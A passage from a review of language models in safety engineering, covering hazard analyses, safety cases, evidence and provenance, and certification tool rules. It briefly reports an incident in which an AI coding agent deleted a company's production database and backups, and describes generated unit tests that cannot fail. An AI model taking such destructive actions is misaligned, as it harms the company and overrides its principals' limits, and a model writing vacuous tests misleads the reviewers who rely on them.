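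Diemert and Weber found that checking even the wrong explanations gave them new ideas, and they suspect that their numbers understate the method's value. That seems fair for two specialists who read every answer closely. But the test was easier than real hazard analysis, because the researchers supplied every question and ChatGPT never had to suggest a cause that nobody had asked about. They also stated in the description that there were no other dangerous events. In trial runs without that sentence, ChatGPT brought up others, such as the water freezing, and an engineer doing a real analysis might want such suggestions.

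*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's STPA results with analyses that human experts had published, one of a car's automatic emergency brake and one of a system that adjusts customers' electricity use to prevent shortages. The published analysis of the brake lists four ways the command to brake can cause harm: no braking, braking without any risk of a collision, braking too late, and braking for too long or too short a time.

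One study compared different ways of dividing a hazard analysis between experts and ChatGPT. In the simplest, ChatGPT received little more than the names of the system and the method, and the experts used its output. In the others, the experts and ChatGPT exchanged information repeatedly during the analysis. ChatGPT was not reliable enough without the experts, but experts who exchanged more information with it could do better than experts working alone. A study would also have to show that experts with a good checklist and the same amount of time could not have matched that gain before crediting it to ChatGPT.

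STPA-specific prompts made the results more relevant, but also more cautious and less complete. Completeness matters more than relevance in hazard analysis, because a reviewer can discard an irrelevant row in a few minutes, whereas a missing row can leave out a hazard as serious as the open clamp on the infusion pump.

The experiment also stopped before the last two steps of STPA, because the published analyses did. In those steps, analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command and what requirement would prevent it, which takes detailed knowledge of the product. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) tried to automate as much of the hazard analysis and risk assessment for autonomous vehicles as possible, and they too concluded that expert review remained crucial.

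The best figures for HAZOP come from a more recent paper, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), though the models it tested are not recent. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same prompt and the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments. Each model had to produce a complete worksheet, dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with an expert's. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios they generated were valid.

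Both results can be true because HAZOP worksheets use a small, repetitive vocabulary. Suppose the expert writes, "Cooling valve sticks open, reactor too cold", and the model writes, "Cooling valve sticks open, reactor too hot". Six of the seven words match, but the model has the temperature effect backwards, and an engineer who followed its row would guard against the wrong accident. Similarity scores are therefore nearly useless for measuring the quality of safety work, and several studies of safety arguments depend on them.

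The low share of valid scenarios also limits how much time a model can save. The cheapest model in the HAZOP study produced a worksheet for about one US cent, but an engineer still has to check it. Gemini produced the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet. At five minutes per scenario, checking them would take nearly three hours, and only about 13 would be valid even at the best rate in the study. Lee and colleagues also found that the suggested safeguards were mostly procedural, meaning they rely on people following instructions. A process engineer would usually also want a safeguard such as a relief valve, which works without the operator.

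### Safety arguments

In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) first tested GPT-4's knowledge of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with 19 questions, such as whether a parent element can have several children. Two graduate students graded the answers from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate). The average was 1.44, which the researchers equated with a university grade of A. GPT-4's errors included giving the wrong shapes for assumptions and justifications.

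Then they had GPT-4 write 32 safety cases, half for an X-ray machine similar to an airport body scanner and half for a car component that detects from tyre noise whether the road is dry. Some prompts included information about the system or the rules of GSN, and some included neither. The two students and a faculty member compared each result with a published safety case for the same system, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The averages were 3.0 for the tyre component and 3.4 for the X-ray machine, or "moderately correct". A program that compared the same texts gave them 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 means that the texts have the same meaning. As in the HAZOP study, the automatic score was much more favourable than the human ratings.

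The raters also judged whether elements missing from the published case would have been reasonable additions. Their ratings were more favourable here, averaging 2.7 for the tyre component and 2.3 for the X-ray machine. Sivakumar and colleagues give an example from the X-ray machine that they regard as a valid addition. An experienced reviewer would probably find the faults in the right-hand column.

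| Element | What GPT-4 wrote | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Compliance with all relevant safety standards and regulations" | It names no standard, so nobody can check it. It also has no verb, so it isn't yet a claim that can be true or false. |
| Strategy | "Argument based on compliance evidence" | It gives no reason why compliance would keep the radiation low. |
| Sub-goal | "Machine design adheres to safety standards" | It repeats the goal above without adding a reason to believe it. |
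| Sub-goal | "Operational procedures align with safety regulations" | The procedures could match the regulations while the operators ignore both. |
| Evidence | "Compliance certification documents" | If the company is writing the safety case to get the machine certified, these documents don't exist yet. |
| Evidence | "Training records and operation manuals" | Training records show who took a course, but not whether the procedures are safe. |

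The most serious fault is that nothing in the fragment concerns radiation, so it would fit unchanged in the safety case for a lift or an infusion pump. The published case at least starts from the danger of excessive radiation. It argues that the causes are gone because the software works as intended and the timer interlock, which limits the exposure, operates correctly. It supports this with formal verification, tests and a fault tree. GPT-4 had no such documents to work from, so it could only name the kind of document that usually appears there.

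A reviewer could fault the published case too. It has only nine elements and assumes that they cover every cause of excessive radiation. A faulty power supply that made the beam too strong, for example, would not belong under either the software or the timer. A model that reproduced this case perfectly would also leave out such causes.

Giving the model a pattern to start from might prevent generic arguments of this kind. Patterns are argument templates that engineers already reuse, with blanks for the system's name, its hazards and so on. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) turned such patterns into formal rules and had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill them in. The models could produce safety cases that followed the patterns, but they had trouble with some relationships between elements and fell short of human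 experts. Such errors can be hard to spot. For example, if a pattern calls for one goal per hazard and the model writes 11 goals for 12 hazards, a reviewer could miss the omission because the diagram still looks tidy.

Odu, Belle and Wang, three researchers from that group, then tried the method on a larger system in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, a 2025 conference paper. They studied the part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, that predicts where other road users will go. They first wrote a safety case with 38 elements by hand, then asked GPT-4o to write one, five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a short request. The detailed prompt contained the argument pattern, a worked example and information about the system, including material the researchers had prepared for their own safety case.

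| Measure (1 is a perfect score) | Detailed prompt | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the handwritten case | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| Overlap of words and phrases (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The difference is large, but much of it is probably because GPT-4o could copy from the researchers' own material. The researchers also asked whether a model could outperform human experts. This experiment could not have shown that, because all three metrics measure similarity to the handwritten case, so a better argument would have scored lower than an exact copy. Nobody rated the quality of the generated cases, though the researchers plan a study in which people will.

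The handwritten case is also a doubtful standard. Two of its authors gave it 1.28 on a scale where 1 is best, but the developers of Apollo had not reviewed it. The hazard analysis behind it used only one guideword, "wrongly", so it covered wrong predictions but not late or missing ones. It assumed that all road users act independently, although a pedestrian often steps out because a car has stopped. One requirement limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to 0.001 metres. No system could predict a pedestrian's path that precisely, and a competent reviewer would have asked for the requirement to be revised. The researchers also had no driving data for the system and assumed that nobody had observed any faulty behaviour.

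### NASA's criticism of the studies

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific support behind the interest in using language models for certification. They found 14 works, including four workshop papers, four preprints and two theses. Some works proposed more than one use: seven proposed that models generate arguments or parts of them, six that models look for defeaters, and four that models translate arguments into a formal language. Eight of the 14 described a study of how well the proposed use worked, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the eight had demonstrated that it did.

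Four works tested a model's knowledge of notations, and the survey's example is the set of 19 questions on which GPT-4 got an A. The answers are in manuals available online, so a model may have seen them in training. More importantly, knowing the notation is only a small part of the job, because an engineer can know every shape in GSN and still not notice that two safeguards depend on the same sensor.

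Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training cut-offs, so a model might have been repeating what it had read in training. The examples were also small. A real aircraft project has to satisfy several long standards on system development, safety assessment and software, and the typical academic example leaves most of that out. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that the examples are good enough to copy, and the X-ray and Apollo cases suggest they are right.

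Other studies compared models or prompts. They usually scored the results against the same kind of human-written example, so they had the same weaknesses. Such a comparison can help a company choose between two models, but the better one may still not be good enough to use.

The criticism of old examples is sound, but it weakens good results more than bad ones. If the X-ray safety case was in GPT-4's training data, GPT-4 should have scored better on it than on an unfamiliar system, yet it still scored only "moderately correct". The small size of the examples probably helped the models too, since ChatGPT made more errors as the water heater became more complex. The early studies may therefore have overestimated the models they tested, although later models could still do much better.

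Graydon and Lehman also have a theoretical reason for doubt. They argue that language models repeat patterns from their training data without regard for truth, and so expect them to struggle with unusual cases. For example, they searched Google for safety cases for "PES", presumably meaning programmable electronic systems. The AI summary treated the term as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. The warning about unusual cases is useful because accidents often come from them. But a theory of how models work can't establish how many hazards a particular model will miss, and one search result is much weaker evidence than the experiments they criticise.

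Graydon and Lehman's question about what to compare models with is more valuable. If a model helps because it has learned common patterns of argument, a company could give its engineers a book of those patterns instead. If it helps because it has learned common defeaters, a checklist might do as well. Unlike a model, neither the book nor the checklist would invent a standard. Savings are also uncertain, because most of the effort in a safety case goes into thinking rather than typing. Better results were a reason for using models in 12 of the 14 works, and lower costs were a reason in six, but Graydon and Lehman found that whether models deliver either was still an open question. They want researchers to test the whole arrangement, including the people who supervise the model.

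### What newer studies have repaired

Some recent studies use better judges. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, had a model analyse a portable system for producing drinking water and asked experts on that system to assess the analysis for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Expert review is a better test than similarity to a published text, because an expert can reject a fluent row that gets the physics wrong and accept a good one that nobody had thought of. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, worked from descriptions of real systems and compared generated hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with the work of experienced engineers. She concluded that models show promise as aids to engineers rather than as replacements. Both papers were for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, a meeting of safety practitioners.

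Researchers have made less progress with the examples they use to test models. Gangopadhyay and colleagues, whose search ended a year after the NASA survey, found that most studies still used public or small cases. They repeated the warning that models may have seen related material in training. They also described multi-step designs, in which one model drafts an analysis and another challenges it, or software retrieves passages from the company's documents before the model writes. Researchers have tested many of these designs on only a few examples.

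In studies that rely on prompts alone, models repeatedly miss rare hazards, write generic or duplicate rows, leave assumptions unstated and propose weak safeguards. Better models will probably help with some of these faults, but a model can't identify a hazard that depends on a company's private drawings without access to them. Retrieval can help by supplying such documents, and it also lets a reviewer trace a row back to its source document.

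*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in any of these experiments, in an STPA tool designed to stop the model from skipping steps. The model first lists the losses, the hazards and the controllers with their commands. For each command, the software then creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action in STPA, and the model has to fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

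This is better than asking for a list of hazards and hoping it is complete. But the slots depend on the list of controllers and commands, which the model writes freely. If the model leaves the nurse out of the analysis of an infusion pump, the software creates no slots for anything the nurse does. Every slot can then be full even though the open clamp is missing from the analysis. The tool's eight automatic checks cover problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and broken links, and none of them would reveal a missing controller.

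Tetteh and colleagues drew up 29 principles for safe tools of this kind, then ran the tool on its own design to see how many would appear in the analysis. Of the principles, 21 concern the analysis itself, for example that constraints should be measurable. The other eight concern the software around it, for example that the tool should log every call to a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight software principles. A weaker pair of models covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

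The difference between the pairs is the best sign in these studies that newer models do better, and it is a reason not to quote the 2023 figures as if they described current models. It is weak evidence about hazards, though, because a program counted a principle as covered if the text contained matching words. The researchers also had a language model judge coverage as a cross-check, and it agreed with the program only modestly (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The subject was a software tool, so the result may not carry over to brakes or pumps.

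The researchers deserve credit for reporting results that went against them. In an early experiment, coverage seemed to jump to the full set, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test with the random settings fixed. Adding the principles to the prompt also didn't steadily increase coverage of the eight machinery principles, and the prompt with no principles did best. Studies that run a model once and publish the score could easily contain false results of the same kind.

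Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool on conventional systems, with models from five suppliers, and got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts can't show how many of the actions were real or how many real ones were missing. At five minutes each, an engineer would need about 15 hours to check all 183.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues have proposed a test that would address most of NASA's objections, and they plan an evaluation in a project called MedSafe. They want to use at least two medical devices, one of which could be an infusion pump function or an alarm, with documents that are new or unseen outside the company. Experts would first prepare their own analyses and record where they disagree. The researchers would then compare a model given only a prompt, a model with access to the device's documents, and a full process with source links, automatic checks and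 expert review.

The evaluators would measure how many of the experts' hazards the model finds, how many of its own entries are correct, how many lack support in the documents, and how long the experts need to review them. They would count a longer list of hazards as a success only if the review also improved. Ideally, they would also report which hazards the model missed. A model that found 38 of the experts' 40 hazards would have 95 per cent coverage, but one of the two it missed could be the open clamp.

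## Can a safety argument written by a model count as evidence?

A safety argument isn't evidence about a system, whether an engineer or a language model writes it. For the infusion pump, the evidence includes how long the monitor took to stop the motor in each of 500 trials. Writing "the monitor stops the motor in time" adds nothing to those measurements. A model's argument may still be sound, and a reader who follows the reasoning and checks the facts can use it. But few readers check everything in a 500-page file, and the source of the text matters for the parts they take on trust.

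### What a document is evidence of

McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, a NASA paper, that evidence is always evidence of something. A rock on the floor beyond a broken window may be evidence that a rock broke the window, or that a rock scratched the floor. It supports either conclusion only alongside other beliefs, for example that the rock wasn't already lying there. They therefore recommend writing out any appeal to evidence as a small argument that states the fact, the conclusion with a qualifier such as "likely", and each background belief that a well-informed opponent might deny.

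In one of their examples, the fact is that a team has carried out an aircraft hazard analysis, and the conclusion is that the team has identified the aircraft's hazards and described them adequately. The background beliefs are that suitable people did the work by standard practice, with accurate specifications and correct assumptions about how crews would react, and that regulators endorse the process.

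The example doesn't involve a language model, but suppose one wrote the table. We would then know only that a table exists in the format of a hazard analysis. The belief that suitable people did the work would be false, unless engineers had done a good deal of work themselves. The table would therefore be weaker support for the conclusion, even if every row were the same as before.

Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, found that safety engineers use the word "evidence" for processes of finding things out, for the resulting information, and for documents. For the pump, these would be the trials, the measured times and the test report. A convincing report used to have trials and measurements behind it, because writing one without them took effort and dishonesty. A language model can write such a report when no trials have been done and nobody intends to deceive.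 Because all three are called "evidence", readers can easily miss that the trials were never done.

Some definitions of evidence don't allow for an artefact that fails to establish the facts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, a 2024 paper, describes evidence as artefacts that establish trustworthy facts about a claim. This shorthand is harmless as long as the artefact does establish those facts.

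One objection is that the line between argument and evidence isn't sharp. Graydon and Holloway point out that any item of evidence could be replaced by further argument. The pump's test report, for instance, rests on an unstated argument that the timer was accurate and that the pumps on the bench were like the ones on sale. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) offer a workable answer in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, which describes their method for building and examining safety cases. People believe a step of reasoning because they understand its justification, and a step based on evidence because of something someone observed or measured. Authors can choose how far to carry the argument, and a model can write that reasoning, but at some point someone has to look at the pump, because the model's text can't supply the observation.

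### Which artefacts can a reader check?

Generated artefacts differ greatly in how much a reader can find out without trusting the model.

| Generated artefact | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that software meets its specification | Run a proof checker | Whether the specification asks for the right thing |
| Test | Run it on the pump | Whether it covers the right conditions |
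| Code | Review it, analyse it and test it | Rare failures, and functions that nobody asked for |
| Hazard list | Have experts examine each row | Hazards that have no row |
| Safety argument | Follow the reasoning and open the evidence | Doubts that no reader thought of |

A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. If the checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter that a model wrote it after a thousand failed attempts. But the proof shows only that the software meets a formal specification. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who observed that mathematics can't settle whether a specification does anything useful.

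A model may also have written the specification. Bloomfield (2025) reported a trial of this kind in a talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*. Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into short logical statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object, and then back into English. The result matched the original directly for 101 claims (35 per cent) and kept the meaning for another 148 (52 per cent). For the other 36 (13 per cent), the meaning changed or was partly lost. In one case, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities".

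Translating back into English exposed many of these losses, but Bloomfield warned that it could hide others. If the model wrongly turns a phrase about a threat assessment into the claim that the assessment is adequate, the English version will also include the word "adequate", and the translation will appear correct. Someone could then write a valid proof based on a claim the engineers never made.

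A generated test is useful because its result comes from the pump. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test, with a weak battery if the original used only fresh ones. A generated test report is worthless if nobody ran the test. Code is also fairly easy to check. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that code either compiles or doesn't and that tests either pass or fail, which helps explain why models have improved so much at programming. The limits on testing described earlier still apply.

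Siddique gives three reasons why hazard analysis has no such clear result. The right answer depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia. Experienced engineers also legitimately disagree, and five of them will draw five different fault trees for the same system. Most importantly, nobody can confirm before a product goes into service that the analysis has found every hazard.

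Bloomfield and Rushby explain that an argument which deals with hazards one at a time also needs a claim that the list includes all of them, singly and in combination. They suggest supporting that claim with evidence that a team used a well-accepted method diligently. A reader can't tell from the finished list whether the team was diligent, so the way people did the work is part of the evidence.

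A program can check part of a safety argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the argument must form one connected structure with a single claim at the top, and each branch must end in evidence or a declared assumption. GPT-4's argument for the X-ray machine, which never mentioned radiation, could probably pass such a check. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. Software can check whether a formal argument is valid, but whether its premises are true depends on the machine. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, another NASA paper, questions whether putting safety arguments into formal logic improves them or is worth the cost.

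Experts also disagree about how strict the reasoning should be. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the higher claim must be true if the claims below it are. They argue that anything weaker has gaps that may hide a safety flaw. McCardel and colleagues reply that real evidence almost never guarantees a conclusion, and that making a step deductive usually means adding a premise that claims too much. The strict form is useful for generated arguments because it requires the premise "these are all the hazards" to be stated, so a reviewer can challenge it. But a model can write that sentence whether or not it is true, so a reviewer shouldn't take its presence as a sign that the list is complete.

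### Does it matter who wrote it?

One view is that a reviewer should judge the content of an argument and ignore its author. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, the argument is good, and rejecting it because a model wrote it is as much a mistake as accepting a bad argument because a respected engineer signed it. Existing practice supports this view. Ji (2026) notes in *AI as Consumer and Participant* that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process.

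Kirilenko (2025) makes a similar argument in *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*. He is chief product officer at Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer. He would let AI tools write code, suggest tests and group defects, as long as everything they produce links to evidence that people can trace and rerun. In his example, conventional tools first sort the findings, and a model then condenses a 50,000-line report on an aerospace program into ten defect patterns in 45 seconds. The links would let an engineer check all ten patterns. But they wouldn't reveal an eleventh that the model had left out, and finding it could mean going back to the 50,000 lines.

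NASA's Graydon and Lehman take a much harsher view of generated text. Following a 2024 paper on ChatGPT, they apply the term "bullshit" to language models, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 definition of it as speech produced without regard for the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. When an experienced engineer writes "we found no other causes of over-infusion", the sentence is a kind of testimony that someone who knows about pumps looked for other causes. A model may write the same sentence because hazard reports usually contain one.

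*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, by Stroud (2026) of the safety consultancy Adelard, describes an incident from April 2026, when the founder of PocketOS reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and backups. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A security analysis that Stroud quotes concluded that current models' ability to state a rule is independent of their ability to follow it under pressure. A generated statement that the author considered all credible hazards should therefore not count as evidence unless another record shows that the author did consider them.

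Graydon and Lehman add that evidence is not an artefact and a safety argument is not a big tree of boxes. The boxes record what engineers have worked out about the system. An engineer who has to write down why the monitor is independent of the motor controller may open the circuit drawing and discover that both read the same flow sensor. If a model writes the explanation, it goes into the file without anyone having discovered the shared sensor. Graydon and Lehman therefore insist that the thinking is the hard part and that no one can automate it away.

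The point about thinking is stronger than the point about truth. Engineers trust thermometers, which have no regard for the truth either, because they have compared them with other thermometers and know how far the readings can be wrong. They could trust a language model's arguments in the same way if researchers established how often those arguments are wrong, and for what kinds of system. In their survey, Graydon and Lehman found no study that had done this for safety arguments. They are therefore right to give generated arguments no weight of their own today, though better studies could justify giving them some.

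A third view is that readers need to know an artefact's provenance, the record of who or what produced each part, from what inputs, and who checked it. Ji's example is a requirement, taken from the illustrations in a modelling-language standard, that a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must stop within 10 metres on a poor road. When Ji asked Claude where the figure came from, it correctly replied that the file gave no source and that stopping so quickly would take about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity, more than tyres can achieve on any surface.

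That was a useful answer, but Claude drew the physics from its training rather than the engineering record, so a different model might have answered differently. Nothing in the file showed whether the 10 metres was a verified result or a placeholder, either. Ji wants every entry to carry its status. Anything a model contributes should be marked as a proposal until it has gone through a defined review and a named person has accepted it. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, a 2026 paper on using generative AI for certification, likewise combines formal arguments with records of provenance.

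The case for considering provenance is clearest when two artefacts are identical. Nurses and pump engineers might produce a 40-row hazard table for the painkiller pump in a three-day workshop, and a model might generate the same table in a minute. Each row is equally true in both tables. But if neither table has a row for interference from mobile phones, the workshop's minutes may show that an engineer raised the subject and explained why the pump's shielding deals with it. The missing row in the generated table gives no reason to think that anyone considered phones.

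A provenance label can show which engineer accepted a row and when, but not whether she thought about it. Ji's paper, for example, discloses that Claude helped with the argument and the editing, and states that the author reviewed and accepted everything the models produced. That is good practice, but a reader still can't tell how thorough the review was.

Bloomfield starts by noting that people write poor safety cases too. He says that some people produce a good case because they struggled, since the effort made them understand the system, while others produce one despite struggling with clumsy tools and long documents. The rest struggle and still produce a bad case. A model would help by removing the clumsy work, but would do harm if it removed the effort of understanding. In his slides, Bloomfield asks why he once preferred the "worse" of two safety reports, and the rest of the talk suggests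 that report gave him more confidence in its authors' understanding.

He said that engineers must now justify using AI, but may in future have to justify not using it. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who compares generated arguments with those an ideal human author would write. The alternative may be an argument that an engineer copied from the last project and adapted in a hurry before the deadline.

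Bloomfield's own trial gives this view modest support. He had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract claims from the report of the HARDENS project and look for defeaters. Both found similar central risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements, and each found some that the other missed. Neither identified the defeater he considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to.

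He then borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. If two people each catch and tag fish from the same lake, a small overlap between their catches suggests that many fish remain uncaught. The estimated total is the first catch times the second, divided by the overlap. With about 40 defeaters listed overall, this method gave an estimated total of about 70. Bloomfield called the figure speculative and not meaningful in itself. It may also be too low, because models trained on similar text tend to find the same defeaters, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. He also said that the long lists can obscure the important issues, and that using the models can replace actual thinking and is "somewhat addictive".

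### How much should a plausible argument change anyone's mind?

A document supports a claim only if it would have been less likely to appear if the claim were false. *Assurance 2.0*, a 2020 manifesto for the method that Bloomfield and Rushby use, requires evidence to discriminate in this way between a claim and its negation. Probability theory can show how much this affects the strength of the evidence.

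Suppose the pump's engineers are 90 per cent confident that the monitor stops the motor in time on any battery the pump accepts. They ask a model to argue for the claim, and it writes something plausible. Models can write plausibly about almost anything, so assume that this would happen 98 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the engineers' confidence should now be

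(0.90 × 0.98) ÷ (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.907,

or about 91 per cent.

Now suppose they test the monitor instead, on batteries at every level of charge. The test passes 95 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. A pass raises their confidence from 90 to about 99 per cent. The table shows both results for 1,000 such claims, 900 of them true. It also includes an argument by a careful human team. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

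| What the engineers see | True claims that give this result | False claims that give this result | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible argument from a model | 882 | 90 | 90.7% |
| A plausible argument from a careful team | 882 | 50 | 94.6% |
| A passed test on all batteries | 855 | 10 | 98.8% |

The row for the careful team is based on the assumption that, for half of the false claims, writing the argument leads somebody to open the test report, notice the fresh batteries and stop. The team's finished argument might match the model's word for word, but it deserves more confidence because the team would have been less likely to finish it if the claim were false. This is the best argument for considering provenance. It also supports Bloomfield, because a team that writes its argument in a hurry after the design is final may stop no more often than the model does, in which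 case its argument deserves no more confidence than the model's.

Asking the model for ten arguments wouldn't help much. Ten independent arguments would raise confidence to about 95 per cent, but a model that can write one plausible argument for a false claim can usually write ten. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the related point that a second piece of evidence adds more weight if it is surprising or diverse compared with the first. A battery test would therefore add more weight to a written argument than a second argument from the same model would.

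A failure by the model would be more informative than a success. On these numbers, it would fail to write a plausible argument for 18 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. After a failure, the engineers' confidence in the claim should drop from 90 to about 64 per cent. Asking a model for an argument may therefore be an easy way to find claims that need attention, even though a plausible argument proves little.

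Figures like these should not go into a real safety case without measurements to support them. Nobody has measured how often models write plausible arguments for false safety claims, so 90 per cent is only a guess. McCardel and colleagues advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence, and cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning against treating real decisions like bets at a roulette table, where everyone knows the odds. The test would also support only one claim about the monitor, and would not help show that the engineers have thought of gravity emptying the bag.

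### Where the four views agree

The views differ little when a program or a physical test can do the checking. If a proof checker accepts a generated proof, someone who judges only content will accept it, and Graydon and Lehman's complaint about regard for the truth is no longer a reason to reject it, because the checker doesn't depend on the model. Ji would still ask who wrote the specification, and Bloomfield's translation trial shows why that matters. Generated tests and code are similar because they are ultimately judged by how the pump behaves.

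A hazard list is harder to judge on content alone. Experts can check every row, but the most important claim is that no hazard is missing, and the rows can't show that. The reader has to ask about provenance, including who looked for hazards, how they looked, and what they knew about the pump. Bloomfield's comparison with people still applies, because a signed table from a human workshop can be incomplete too.

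Engineers can therefore use a generated list to add hazards. A row about gravity flow is useful whatever its source, and they can check it against the pump. But they shouldn't use the list as evidence that no other hazards exist. For that they need a record of a search by people who know the device, and even that record only makes it likely that no hazards were missed.

Advocates of all four views want a qualified person to understand the safety argument itself before anyone relies on it. Kirilenko, despite his interest in selling such tools, agrees with NASA that a qualified human must build and sign off the argument. Ji requires human review before a model's contribution joins the authoritative record. Bloomfield wants to separate producing documents from the understanding they are meant to show. *Understanding* (2026) goes further and proposes a Personal Understanding Statement, in which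 each person with a role in a decision sets out what they understand. Such a statement would be harder to fake than a signature, though a model could also draft it.

Graydon and Lehman disagree with Bloomfield about whether a person who receives a finished argument will understand the system as well as one who had to write it. Graydon and Lehman doubt it, noting that supervising is a different task from writing and that nobody knows how well people supervise. Bloomfield hypothesizes that searching for defeaters builds understanding and that a model can help with the search. Both claims are about how people behave, so experiments could test them.

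Models will probably gain acceptance as critics of safety arguments before they gain it as authors. If a model suggests that the testers used only fresh batteries, an engineer can check the report in a few minutes, so the suggestion is useful even if the model is often wrong. If trials showed that engineers with a model regularly found serious defeaters that engineers without one missed, a company that skipped such an inexpensive check would struggle to justify the omission after an accident. Nothing comparable would yet oblige a company to let a model write the argument.

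## How do certifiers treat engineering artefacts written by a model?

Certifiers mostly treat a language model as another software tool and hold the company using it responsible for whatever the company submits. The rules for tools, which predate language models, let a company either check a tool's output fully or show that the tool can be trusted. Authorities have begun to explain how these rules apply to generated artefacts, though mostly in drafts, plans and conference papers. The rules work well for generated tests but badly for generated hazard lists.

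### Check the output or qualify the tool

A compiler translates programmers' code into a program that a processor can run. A faulty compiler could put an error into an aircraft's software that no programmer wrote. Companies still rarely qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program and expect to find such an error. When nobody checks a tool's output this way, the company has to qualify the tool.

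DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires a tool to be qualified if it replaces, shortens or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the qualification work for five tool qualification levels (TQLs). The most demanding, TQL-1, applies to a tool that writes code for the most critical software when nobody checks the code. TQL-5 applies to most tools that can overlook an error but not introduce one. If the company also uses such a tool's results to justify skipping other checks, the level rises to TQL-4 for the two most critical grades of software. DO-178C isn't a law, but authorities accept it as a way to comply with the law, and few manufacturers try another.

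For cars, ISO 26262 Part 8 has engineers assess each tool for a particular use. They first judge tool impact, which is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to reveal one. If it could, they estimate tool error detection, which is how likely they are to prevent or notice the malfunction. These two judgements determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| Could a malfunction add an error or hide one? | Confidence that someone would prevent or notice it | Result |
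|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Anything lower | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the company can use the tool without qualifying it. At the other levels the company can cite a record of successful use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, test the tool, or use one developed under a safety standard. The function's integrity level determines which of these methods the standard recommends.

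IEC 61508 sorts tools by what they produce. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the finished program. A T2 tool helps with testing or verification, so it could miss a defect but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the program. For T2 and T3, engineers assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail. For T3, they also need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or manual.

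### A model that drafts unit tests

Suppose a company makes a brake temperature monitor for aircraft, cars and factory machines, so all three standards apply. One requirement is that a sensor reading of 1,000 means 250°C. A language model drafts 200 unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of the software with a chosen input and compare the result with an expected value. The engineers run the tests, and a coverage tool records which lines of the software the tests reach.

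A bad test written by a model can't introduce an error into the monitor, because the test isn't part of the product, but it can miss an error already there. Under DO-178C, the model is therefore a tool that could fail to detect an error. Under ISO 26262 it has tool impact TI2, and under IEC 61508 it is a class T2 support tool.

The classification then depends on whether anyone would notice a bad test, and coverage figures alone are not enough to reveal one. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives an example of a generated test for a similar temperature function. The test calls the function with the reading of 1,000 and compares the result with what the same function returns for 1,000. The coverage tool counts the lines as tested, but the test can never fail. If the function wrongly returned 300°C, the test would compare 300 with 300 and pass.

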